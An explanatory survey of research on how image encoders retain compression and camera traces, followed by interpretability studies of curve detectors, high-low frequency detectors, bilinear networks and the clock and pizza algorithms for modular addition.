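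JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of waves and rounds the strengths of the waves, more coarsely at lower quality settings. Ramos and colleagues recompressed ImageNet photographs, each with one of six combinations of settings, all of fairly high quality. With the best caption-trained encoders, the probe identified the combination more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. It also exceeded 80 per cent in identifying which of three levels of sharpening or three amounts of resizing had been used, where guessing gives 33 per cent. The interpolation formula used in resizing was the hardest to identify, but with the best encoders the probe still scored well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The encoders trained on images alone generally retained the least information about this processing.

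Camera labels need more care, because photographers choose their equipment to suit the subject. If people photograph birds with long lenses, a probe can predict the focal length by recognising a bird. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their metadata, and split them so that no photographer had images in both the training and test sets. They also covered 95 per cent of each photograph, leaving only the border visible, which left the encoders unable to recognise ImageNet objects.

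The probes still predicted the camera's manufacturer and model, exposure time, aperture, light sensitivity and focal length better than chance. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 per cent of the time. Probes on every caption-trained encoder were right more than 20 per cent of the time, and some more than 30. Encoders trained on images alone came closer to the others in this test, and did best on some labels. Accuracy was higher when the researchers left the photographs uncovered, so the contents do contain some information about the camera. Colour fringes also tend to be widest at the border, so this test might favour lens traces over others.

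### When a trace changes the answer

A vector can contain a trace that nothing depends on, so Ramos and colleagues also classified photographs by finding the images with the most similar vectors and taking their most common label. To help this method, they gave images of the correct class the same compression setting as the test photograph and all other images a different one. To hinder it, they reversed the settings.

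Accuracy differed a lot between the two arrangements for many caption-trained encoders and some trained on class labels. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. These arrangements are extreme cases, since the researchers had to build a new reference collection for each test photograph. When they assigned the settings at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all the images had the same setting.

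In a test for camera traces, 730 scenes were each photographed twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each of 47 image encoders was given one photograph and had to find the other one of the same scene. All of them did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the given photograph than when they came from the other type. One encoder's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to below 85 per cent. However, a phone from 2018 and a compact camera from 2008 can produce visibly different colours and contrast, so the result could come from differences that people can see.

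### Tying compression to classes

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tried to find out why encoders retain these traces. They suspected that certain subjects tend to come with certain cameras and settings in the training data, so that a trace helps to predict the class or the caption. They used three measures:

- *Metadata prediction* is the accuracy of a linear probe that reads a camera or processing label from the vectors.
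- *Semantic prediction* is the accuracy with which the most similar vectors identify the object in a photograph.
- *Semantic distraction* is the difference in accuracy between the helpful and unhelpful arrangements. If accuracy is 80 per cent in one and 70 per cent in the other, the distraction is 10 points. For cameras, it is the same kind of difference in the search for the second photograph.

Two encoders can score the same on the first measure and differently on the third. Suppose an encoder describes each image with two numbers, one for the animal and one for the compression. A photo of a frog has the vector (1.0, 0.1), a photo of another frog with different compression has (0.8, −0.1), and a photo of a toad with the same compression as the first has (0.5, 0.1). The second frog is 0.28 away from the first and the toad is 0.50 away, so a search for the image nearest the first frog returns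 the second frog. If a second encoder makes the compression number five times larger, the second frog is 1.02 away and the search returns the toad, which is still 0.50 away. A probe can read the compression from the sign of its number equally well in both encoders, but the compression causes distraction only in the second.

Metadata prediction therefore helps show whether a vector contains a trace, and distraction helps show whether comparisons between vectors depend on that trace. Neither tests the encoder's own output. CLIP, for example, matches images to captions, and a trace would affect the match only if the captions' vectors also varied along the trace's direction.

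Stojnić and colleagues first compared networks trained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet with networks trained on its larger version, which has about 21,000 classes. They measured the association between JPEG settings and classes with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.047 in the smaller collection and 0.067 in the larger, and the networks trained on the larger one were more sensitive to traces. This is weak evidence because the collections differ in many other ways, and with so many classes the standard formula would give about 0.03 and 0.04 by chance.

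A controlled experiment is more convincing because it keeps the photographs the same. The researchers randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of the 1,000 classes. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They then trained a ResNet50 from scratch for each of seven values of p. About 45 classes share each setting, so the setting alone can't identify a class, but it can rule out most classes.

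As p rose, the JPEG setting became easier to read from the vectors and distraction increased. Semantic prediction on ordinary photographs barely changed at low p but fell at high p. When the researchers recompressed the test photographs by the same rule as the training images, semantic prediction rose instead. The test photographs showed the same objects in both cases, so the vectors must have grouped images partly by compression. Vision transformers gave similar results.

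It is less clear that such correlations explain why ordinary networks are sensitive to traces. When p was zero, the accuracy of predicting JPEG metadata was close to chance, and lower than for a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that ImageNet's own correlations matter. But at p = 0 the compression also varied at random within every class, which trains a network to ignore it.

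In another run, Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on AI-generated images that all had the same JPEG settings, so the settings couldn't predict the class. The probe still identified the JPEG setting of new images 29.9 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing, and the network was about as sensitive as one trained on the original ImageNet. They suggest that the image generator had reproduced traces from its own training photographs. Alternatively, networks may retain compression traces by default, because they need fine detail for other reasons, unless training makes the traces useless or misleading. The experiments show that a correlation between settings and classes can cause sensitivity, but not that it is the only cause.

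### One trace makes others easier to read

Only compression was tied to the classes in these runs, but resizing and the camera's manufacturer and aperture also became easier to read from the vectors. The networks therefore seem to have become more sensitive to low-level signals in general, rather than just learning 22 JPEG patterns. The traces may also overlap, since compression, resizing and sharpening all alter fine detail, and cameras compress the pictures they take. A network that measures fine detail could use it to help identify all these traces.

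Stojnić and colleagues also probed each of the five blocks of layers in ResNet50. After two blocks, every version they tested carried strong traces. In the network trained on the original ImageNet, the traces became harder to read in the deepest blocks. In the network trained with a strong link between compression and class, traces of both compression and resizing kept getting easier to read.

### Camera settings in captioned photographs

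For cameras, Stojnić and colleagues used Re-LAION-2B, a very large collection of captioned web images, about 40 million of which come with camera metadata. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that the camera metadata differed clearly between some topics. For example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

They then built three training sets of 6.4 million images. The first was a random sample, in which the association between topics and camera settings, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.255. For the second, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity, which raised the association to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered it to 0.166. They trained networks on each set using CLIP's method.

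The set with the strongest association consistently produced the most distraction and the worst semantic prediction. The set with the weakest gave the best semantic prediction and tended to produce the least distraction. Metadata prediction didn't clearly follow the same order. Stojnić and colleagues call that result "less conclusive" and argue that distraction is the more important sign of sensitivity.

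The example with the frogs and the toad shows how this could happen, since a trace can take up more of the vector without becoming easier to read. But the result doesn't support one part of their hypothesis, that stronger correlations make networks encode more metadata. The design is also weaker than the one with JPEG settings, because the three sets contain different photographs. Limiting each combination to 40 topics may have made the training images less varied, which by itself could worsen semantic prediction.

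### Blurring, colour changes and adversarial removal

Encoders trained on images alone usually see heavily altered copies of their training images, which might be why they retain fewer traces. Ramos and colleagues tested this by training a CLIP-style encoder with and without random blurring, colour changes (*colour jitter*) and conversion to greyscale. The alterations made the processing labels much harder for a probe to read. Their effect on the camera labels was smaller and less consistent. Heavy alterations can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP retains less about JPEG compression than some other caption-trained encoders that were also trained without them.

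Stojnić and colleagues found similar results with ResNet50. Blur alone made the network less sensitive to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces, while blur, colour jitter and greyscale together reduced both.

The researchers also developed a way to remove traces from an encoder after training, by passing its vectors through an extra linear layer. First, they trained a classifier to predict JPEG settings from the layer's output. Then they trained the layer to make the classifier's predictions as uninformative as possible, while pushing apart the vectors of images with the same setting and keeping the output close to the original vectors. They repeated these two steps ten times.

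The table shows the results for a ResNet50 trained on the original ImageNet. Guessing would identify the JPEG setting 16.7 per cent of the time and the manufacturer 11.1 per cent.

| | JPEG setting read | Manufacturer read | Semantic prediction | JPEG distraction | Camera distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Blur, colour jitter and greyscale | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
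| Adversarial removal | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 points | 1.6 points |

Both methods almost eliminated distraction from JPEG compression, but the probe could still identify the compression setting better than chance, so the vectors still contained a trace that hardly affected comparisons between them. The extra layer also reduced distraction from the camera, although it had learned only from JPEG labels, which is more evidence that the traces share directions. In released encoders such as CLIP, the layer reduced sensitivity to the traces without making semantic prediction worse.

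Removing traces often improved accuracy on unusual test images too, especially for the most sensitive encoders. Training with blur, colour jitter and greyscale raised ResNet50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent. That gain is weak evidence about metadata, though, because training on greyscale pictures would probably help a network with sketches anyway.

### Detecting generated images

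Traces can also help detect AI-generated images. Stojnić and colleagues classified images as real or AI-generated by finding the most similar vector in a labelled collection. The ordinary ResNet50 averaged 57.3 per cent across 19 test sets, little better than chance. Networks trained with a strong link between compression and class did noticeably better. The researchers conclude that sensitivity to traces partly explains why CLIP's vectors are good for detecting generated images.

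CLIP may also rely on more visible cues. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) trained a linear detector on CLIP's vectors for real photographs and generated versions of the same scenes. The detector tended to give images with clean framing and high clarity higher scores for being generated, and images with a documentary look or the texture of instant film lower ones. A detector that could use only 168 such descriptions had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.921 using the full vectors. But Willi and colleagues measured these qualities with CLIP itself, so a faint trace could raise an image's score for "clean framing" as well as its score for being generated. The full detector also did worse than guessing on a collection made mostly by an older kind of generator, so it hadn't learned a general sign of generated images.

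Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, found without training a classifier that paintings by people and by AI form largely separate groups along the directions in which their CLIP vectors vary most. Average colour and other simple pixel statistics differed too little to explain this. The groups stayed mostly separate when Asperti converted the paintings to greyscale or shrank them to 112 pixels across, and overlapped substantially only at 24 pixels. The separation at 112 pixels counts against compression as the main cause, since shrinking removes much of the fine detail that carries compression traces.

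Asperti also saved the images as PNG files and found that the vectors didn't change. That test can't rule out compression traces, because PNG preserves every pixel, including any marks from earlier JPEG compression. A more informative test trained a classifier on small crops. It did no better than guessing when the crops' width was 10 per cent of the painting's shorter side, but reached 94 per cent accuracy when it was 40 per cent, so the relevant patterns probably extend over fairly large areas.

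The patterns that separate the two groups of paintings may still be hard to see. Asperti could move a painting's vector a long way along the main direction by changing pixel values by less than 5 per cent of the full range, which left the painting looking almost the same. This shows that the direction is sensitive to faint patterns, but not that faint patterns separate the two groups.

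## Reading the weights of image classifiers

A probe can recover the compression setting from an encoder's vectors, but it doesn't show how the encoder measures that setting. Researchers have to look at the weights to find that out. Several groups have used this method to work out the calculations in parts of trained image classifiers.

### Means, variances and covariances

A row of four pixels with brightness (2, 4, 4, 6), in arbitrary units, has a mean of 4. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.

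Equal weights give the mean, as in unit A. A network could compute the mean of a large image with flat filters followed by *average pooling*, which averages a filter's outputs over all positions.

No weighted sum can compute a variance, because doubling every pixel doubles a weighted sum but quadruples the variance. The network has to subtract the mean from each pixel, square the results and average them. Most image networks have no squaring step, but they can approximate one with ReLUs. For example,

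ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(−x − 1)

equals 0, 1 and 4 when x is 0, ±1 and ±2, and follows straight lines in between. Somebody looking for a variance in the weights should therefore look for pairs of filters with opposite signs, several thresholds, and equal weights where the results are added up.

A covariance requires multiplying two values, a and b, which a network can also do with squares:

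ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) ÷ 4

The product of two values is the square of their sum minus the square of their difference, all divided by 4. For 4 and 6, this gives (100 − 4) ÷ 4 = 24. One filter adds the two values, another subtracts one from the other, and the next layer gives the squares of these results opposite signs. Averaging the products over the image, then subtracting the product of the two values' averages, gives the covariance.

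### The shuffling test

As with the four-pixel photograph, rearranging this patch to (6, 2, 4, 4) doesn't change the mean or variance, but the output of an edge filter with the weights (−1, −1, 1, 1) falls from 4 to 0. One possible test is therefore to shuffle an image's pixels many times and record a unit's output each time. If the output changes, the unit isn't computing the mean, the variance or any combination of the two.

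If the output stays the same after shuffling, it could still depend on the brightest pixel, the median or the number of pixels above 3, since shuffling doesn't change those either. Patches with the same mean and variance but different pixel values can help distinguish some of these possibilities. For example, the patch (2.6, 2.6, 5.4, 5.4) has almost the same mean and variance as the original, but its brightest pixel is 5.4 instead of 6.

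Shuffling the pixels changes some low-order statistics. The covariance between each pixel and its right-hand neighbour is 0.44 in the original patch and −1.33 in the rearranged one. Comparing an image with the average picture of a class, as classifiers seem to do early in training, also depends on where each pixel is. So a unit that fails the test might still be computing a low-order statistic that depends on position.

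The test is harder to interpret in a deep network. A shuffled photograph looks like static, unlike the images the network was trained on, so a unit that tracks average greenness in ordinary photographs might respond to the static for unrelated reasons. Many networks also pad the borders of an image with zeros, which makes the weighting of pixels in an average slightly uneven. A deep unit might also average a texture over the whole image. Shuffling single pixels would destroy the texture, but shuffling large tiles would mostly preserve it, so trying several tile sizes would help show the scale at which arrangement matters.

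### Networks that multiply

The squares are easier to find in a *bilinear* layer, which replaces the usual nonlinear step by multiplying pairs of weighted sums. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, showed how to rewrite such a layer without changing what it computes. For any chosen output, such as the score for the digit 5,

output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

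Each eigenvector v is a pattern over the input x, and its eigenvalue λ is a number that gives the pattern's importance and sign. The formula for ab has this form, with a + b and a − b as the patterns. The variance of four pixels has an eigenvalue of 0 for the uniform pattern and ¼ for each of three others. A layer that measured the variance of a whole image would therefore have hundreds of equal eigenvalues.

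Pearce and colleagues trained shallow networks on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and did not find low-level statistics that no human would design. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each class were large enough to matter, and keeping just a handful lowered accuracy by only about 0.01 per cent. For the digit 5, the two most important positive patterns responded to the top stroke in different positions, and the next two to the bottom of the digit. In the clothing network, the main patterns detected edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. The top patterns were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

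In digit networks trained without added noise, the same method revealed that some patterns gave weight to outlying pixels near the edge of the image, a cue no engineer would want. Using the weights alone, Pearce and colleagues built a mask that made the network misclassify digits by changing only pixels active in under 1 per cent of the images. Adding random noise to the training images made the patterns look more like digits. The cue was low-level and brittle, but it was easy to describe from a plot of the weights.

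They also tried the method on a task with a known answer. The network had to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. Only one eigenvalue was large, and its pattern matched the target. Other researchers had solved the same puzzle for an ordinary network, but needed the training images and a hint.

These results come from networks with a single bilinear layer, but most image classifiers have many layers, none of them bilinear. In a deeper network, researchers would also need to know which of a layer's outputs are worth explaining.

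### Evidence for curve detectors

The best-known attempt to read the weights of a full-sized classifier concerns ten neurons in InceptionV1. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curve Detectors* that each detects curves facing a particular way. They chose curves partly because curves are only slightly more complex than edges, are easy to draw, and appear only a few layers from the input.

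They used several kinds of evidence:

- When they optimised an image to activate one of the neurons, the result always contained curves, even when they rewarded variety. Such images can be misleading on their own.
- Cammarata labelled over 800 image crops without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded. The strongest responses came mostly from crops he had labelled as curves.
- Many of the photographs with the strongest responses showed clocks, so a person might have labelled the neuron a clock detector. The researchers traced the response back to units in the previous layer and found that it came from the curved rim.
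- When they rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew.
- Simple drawings of curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference.

The match with curves is good but incomplete. Images that Cammarata labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's activity, weighted by strength. The researchers attribute much of the rest to labelling errors, because tracing the responses revealed faint curves that he had missed. However, they traced the responses to units that themselves detect lines and curves, so this method might make almost any image appear to contain a curve.

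Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the neurons' responses by several standard deviations, so the description "detects curves facing this way" only roughly predicts how a neuron behaves on new images.

### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out how the network assembles these neurons. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter describes the main steps:

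1. Early units act as Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle.
2. The next units combine these into rough line detectors.
3. Later units combine the rough lines into better line detectors and early curve detectors.
4. The final curve neurons have positive weights for lines and early curves that lie along the preferred curve.

Many of the units are rotated copies of one another, so explaining one copy largely explains the others. Shah estimates that this makes the circuit about 50 times easier to explain.

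One of the researchers then set around 50,000 replacement weights by hand, without looking at the originals. The resulting curve neurons responded to drawn curves roughly as InceptionV1's did, across a range of sizes and orientations. They were not robust to changes in colour and texture, which the original neurons mostly ignore. The published comparison covers the neurons' responses to drawings, not how well the whole classifier would work with the replacement weights.

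Replacing the component with a hand-written version is the most direct test of whether a person could have designed it. The core of the component passes, because a person wrote a working version using an algorithm that other people can follow. But that person had already spent a long time studying the trained network, and *Curve Detectors* describes finding curves in natural photographs as an arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision. The replacement therefore shows that a person could design the core after seeing a solution, but not that an engineer would have invented it.

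The missing tolerance for colour and texture also matters because, if the original circuit uses any unfamiliar pixel statistics, they could be in the part that handles real photographs, and clean drawings would not reveal them.

### Ten detectors or one circle

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the ten neurons may not be the best units to explain. It used a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns groups of directions instead of single ones. One group of 16 directions was active for curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve was rotated, the part of the network's internal vector along these directions traced a closed loop. This loop is a *manifold*, a curve or surface along which a network represents a quantity, here the drawn curve's orientation.

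Three waves accounted for 89 per cent of the variation around the loop. They complete one, two and three cycles as the curve turns through 360 degrees, and accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent respectively.

A neuron can use such waves to respond to a narrow range of angles. Suppose it adds three equally strong waves, cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ, where θ is the distance from its preferred angle. The sum is 3 at the preferred angle and −1 at both 90 and 180 degrees away. A neuron that used only the second wave would respond equally to curves facing opposite ways. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues think this is why some of the network's curve neurons respond to both.

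This result doesn't establish that the network detects curves by a Fourier method. Any set of smooth, overlapping responses that covers a circle has most of its variation in slow waves, so a row of ordinary curve detectors could produce much the same result. The researchers found a large difference from a random baseline, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Ten detectors and one loop may both be accurate descriptions of the same calculation.

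### A detector that nobody expected

High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail next to smooth content, are a more useful test for unfamiliar features than curve detectors, which are easy to imagine in advance. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) reports 15 of these unexpected neurons in InceptionV1.

These neurons come close to computing a low-level statistic. In the row of pixels (1, 5, 1, 5, 3, 3, 3, 3), both halves have an average brightness of 3, so a filter that subtracts one half's average from the other's gives 0. But neighbouring pixels differ by an average of 4 on the left and 0 on the right, so a unit that compares these two numbers detects the change in detail.

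InceptionV1 does something similar with learned textures. Schubert and colleagues found that the strongest weights into all 15 neurons come from the same two clusters of earlier units, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns. The weights for fine patterns are positive on one side and negative on the other, and the weights for coarse patterns are the reverse. They ignored the nonlinear steps in between when tracing some of these connections, but they used drawings with controlled frequencies to confirm what each cluster responds to.

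The weights leading out of these neurons suggest what the neurons are for. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer that are most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries. Most of those eight respond regardless of which side has the detail. Similar neurons appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, about a third of the way through each network.

The feature isn't very alien, since photographers already use a blurred background to make a subject stand out.

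### A counterpart in mice

Brains may use a similar feature. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed mice thousands of photographs while recording from neurons in the first visual area of the cortex. They trained networks to predict each neuron's response, used the networks to generate images that should activate that neuron strongly, and showed those images to the same mice.

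For many neurons, the preferred image had two parts. One had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a certain texture. In a sample of 1,200 neurons, 77 per cent preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part, and about 5 per cent preferred the reverse. In the living animals, blanking the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74 per cent of its original strength, and blanking the texture part reduced it to 33 per cent.

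Ding and colleagues say that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors. Unlike those detectors, the mouse neurons also prefer particular textures, and swapping in another neuron's texture lowered their response. The researchers also used the predictive networks, rather than recordings, to test whether the neurons prefer object boundaries. Still, they confirmed the basic finding about two-part images in real neurons, which makes it less likely that comparing fine and coarse detail is peculiar to artificial networks.

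### Simple features in a finished classifier

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, took a broader approach. They extracted 10,000 directions from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and measured how early in the network a linear probe could read each one:

complexity = 1 − average readability across layers

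If a colour feature has a readability of 0.9 at every layer, its complexity is 0.1. If another feature scores 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 at four successive layers, its average is 0.3 and its complexity is 0.7. Complexity measures how easily a probe can extract the information, not whether it is present. For instance, shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would preserve all the information but make it harder to use.

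The simplest groups of features included colours typical of grass and sky, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. The most complex included whiskers, insect legs, ears and curves. By the end of training, the simpler features tended to contribute more to the network's class scores, and the most important features had become readable at earlier layers.

This is compatible with the experiments in which grafted pixel statistics lost their influence late in training, because the statistics in those experiments conflicted with every other cue.

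The results suggest that simple cues are important in a finished classifier, but they don't show that those cues are pixel averages. A probe early in the network could be picking up average greenness, green in a certain place, or a fine green texture. Shuffling pixels and tiles would help distinguish these possibilities.

### How much of each network have researchers explained?

One objection to the work on InceptionV1 is that researchers chose the neurons that were easiest to explain. The objection has some force because the work covers a small part of the network. The ten curve neurons are about 2 per cent of the 480 in their layer, and the 15 high-low frequency detectors are about 6 per cent of the 256 in theirs. The handwritten circuit has 50,000 weights, while the whole network has roughly 7 million.

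Olah's group also sorted the units in the first five layers into families. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, two simple families covered 85 per cent of the first layer's units, while the fifth layer needed more than a dozen complex ones. Sorting covers many more units than rebuilding, but putting a unit in a family takes far less evidence than rebuilding it.

The other studies have different gaps. Fel, Béthune and colleagues scored all 10,000 of their directions and sorted them into 150 groups, but inspected only 30 of the groups. Pearce and colleagues answer the objection best, because their method accounts for every weight in a bilinear layer and they could check that the patterns they left out hardly affected accuracy. But their classifiers were small, and they found the patterns that count against a digit less intuitive than those that count towards it.

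One good example is enough to show that a classifier contains some parts that people can understand, so it matters little for that claim how the neurons were selected. But the selection matters a great deal for the broader claim by Olah and colleagues that most neurons are understandable. A fairer test would be to choose neurons at random and try to rebuild each one by hand, including its response to real photographs. That would take a lot of work, since the curve researchers expected to spend a week on their ten neurons and spent months.

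## Small networks trained on modular arithmetic

Reading the weights of a full-sized classifier is slow, so some researchers study networks with a few hundred neurons on tasks with a few thousand possible inputs, where they can test an explanation on every input. They usually use modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which counting starts again at a number called the modulus. For a clock, the modulus is 12.

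These networks receive numbers as arbitrary symbols with random initial embeddings, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3. Researchers train each network on part of an addition table and test it on the rest. Most of these networks first memorise the examples and only much later begin to get new sums right, a pattern called *grokking*.

### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. Other researchers have since named its procedure the *clock*:

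1. The embedding places each number at an angle around a circle.
2. The middle layers add the two angles.
3. The output layer scores every possible answer by how close its angle is to the total, and the highest score wins.

For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 can be computed by adding angles on a circle. If the numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around the circle, starting with 0 at 0°, they are 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, a full turn plus 51.4°. That is the position of 1, which is correct because 8 is 1 modulo 7.

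The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, and adds angles with trigonometric identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 3 and 5, this gives (−0.90 × −0.22) − (0.43 × −0.97) = 0.62, the cosine of 51.4°.

The network does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, every angle is k times as large, which changes the order of the numbers. Modulo 7, the order around the circle with frequency 2 is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. If p is the modulus, each circle gives a possible answer c the score

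cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ p)

and the output layer adds up the scores. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the circle with frequency 1 gives the right answer a score of 1, but it also gives 0 and 2 a score of 0.62. If the circles with frequencies 2 and 3 vote too, with equal weight, the right answer gets 3 and every wrong answer gets −0.5. Voting matters more when the modulus is large. Modulo 113, a single circle would put the right answer only 0.0015 ahead of its nearest rivals.

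Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An engineer would probably have started with 1, 2 and 3, but the network's frequencies work just as well, because multiplying every number by 14 leaves the pattern of sums unchanged.

The best evidence for this account comes from ablation. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the loss rose considerably. When they removed everything except those frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent. Ten directions carry the sines and cosines from the neurons to the output. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and deleting them made the network perform worse than random guessing. The loss was tiny to begin with, so the improvements matter less than the network's ability to work without everything else.

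The network's accuracy did not show when it learned this. Its procedure began to form after about 1,400 passes through the training data, but accuracy on new sums stayed low until about 9,400 passes, when the network started to lose the sums it had memorised.

### The pizza procedure

The identity for cos(x + y) multiplies a quantity that depends on one number by one that depends on the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from one token by a weight that may depend on another token. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and held the attention weights constant in some of them. Those networks still learned to add perfectly, but by a method the researchers call the *pizza*.

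The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. Modulo 7, 3 and 5 add up to 1, and their midpoint is at 205.7°. The numbers 0 and 1 also add up to 1, but their midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 25.7°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each line runs down the middle of two opposite slices of the pizza. Doubling the midpoint's angle identifies the line, since 205.7° and 25.7° both double to 51.4° once full turns are removed.

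A network can double an angle using only absolute values, each of which it can make from two ReLUs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. For the midpoint at 205.7°, this formula and its counterpart for the sine give a doubled angle of 52.7° instead of 51.4°, which is still much closer to the angle for 1 than to the angle for any other answer.

The method fails when two numbers lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. A prime modulus above 2 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers have midpoints very close to the centre. The pizza's score therefore contains an extra factor, which shrinks as the numbers approach opposite positions:

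|cos(πk(a − b) ÷ p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ p)

Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting a network with fixed attention to one of its circles. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and whether it got a sum right depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, which place different pairs of numbers opposite each other, it reached 91.4 per cent. On a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores, and the clock formula 75 per cent. Humans can understand the pizza formula well enough to predict which sums a restricted network will get wrong.

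When the researchers gradually strengthened the attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. So two networks trained on the same task can both get every sum right and still use different algorithms.

Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' standard for circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The standard was strict, requiring the four main patterns in the embedding to be almost pure waves. But some of the embeddings formed lines or twisted three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for future work.

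### One rectangle per neuron

These studies showed which waves enter the neurons and which come out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons in pizza networks do this by together approximating an integral (the area under a curve) with rectangles, as students learn to do.

For one circle, let x be the angle of the sum a + b and y the angle of a possible answer c. The integral is

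∫ ReLU(cos(x/2 + φ)) · cos(y + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(x − y)

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the network needs, since it is highest when c is the correct sum.

Each neuron has its own phase, φ. The midpoint of a and b lies in the direction x/2 or directly opposite, and the integral has the same value either way. The neuron's activity is ReLU(cos(x/2 + φ)) multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, and its output weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(y + 2φ). The activity times the output weight gives the height of one rectangle, leaving out the midpoint's distance, which is the same for every neuron on that circle. The neuron's overall strength sets the rectangle's width, and the sum of the neurons' contributions is the total area.

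The phase has to double between a neuron's input and its output because the midpoint gives only half the angle of the sum. If θ = x/2 + φ, then y + 2φ equals 2θ − (x − y), which contains the whole of x. Expanding cos(2θ − (x − y)) gives a cos 2θ term and a sin 2θ term. Over a full circle, the sine term cancels and the cosine term leaves ⅔ cos(x − y).

A few rectangles give a decent estimate of the area. For the correct answer, the exact area is 0.667. Twelve evenly spaced neurons, with one at the peak of the curve, would give 0.715, and 24 would give 0.678. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, a circle had over a hundred neurons.

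The weights of that network fit this account well. Each neuron responded mainly to one frequency, and its output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase. The phases, which the researchers call roughly uniform, cover the whole circle, but the gaps between them vary almost as much as they would if the phases were scattered at random, so the neurons don't form a regular grid.

Yip and colleagues tested whether they understood the neurons by trying to bound the estimate's error using only the weights, a stronger test than measuring the error by running every input. They split ReLU(z) into z/2, which contributes nothing to the integral, and |z|/2, which accounts for all of it. The resulting curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the rectangle's height can be wrong by at most 2d. They added up these worst cases for all the rectangles and included an allowance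 for phases that weren't exactly doubled. The total is a single bound that holds for every a, b and c, and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

Their limit on the error was between 48 and 70 per cent of the integral's average size, depending on the circle, while the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. The limit is informative because it is below 100 per cent. It is much larger than the actual error because rectangles that are too tall partly compensate for others that are too short, and the researchers had no quick way to calculate how much. They also trained 150 more networks from different starting weights. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and its output, and the actual errors were below 10 per cent for most of the circles.

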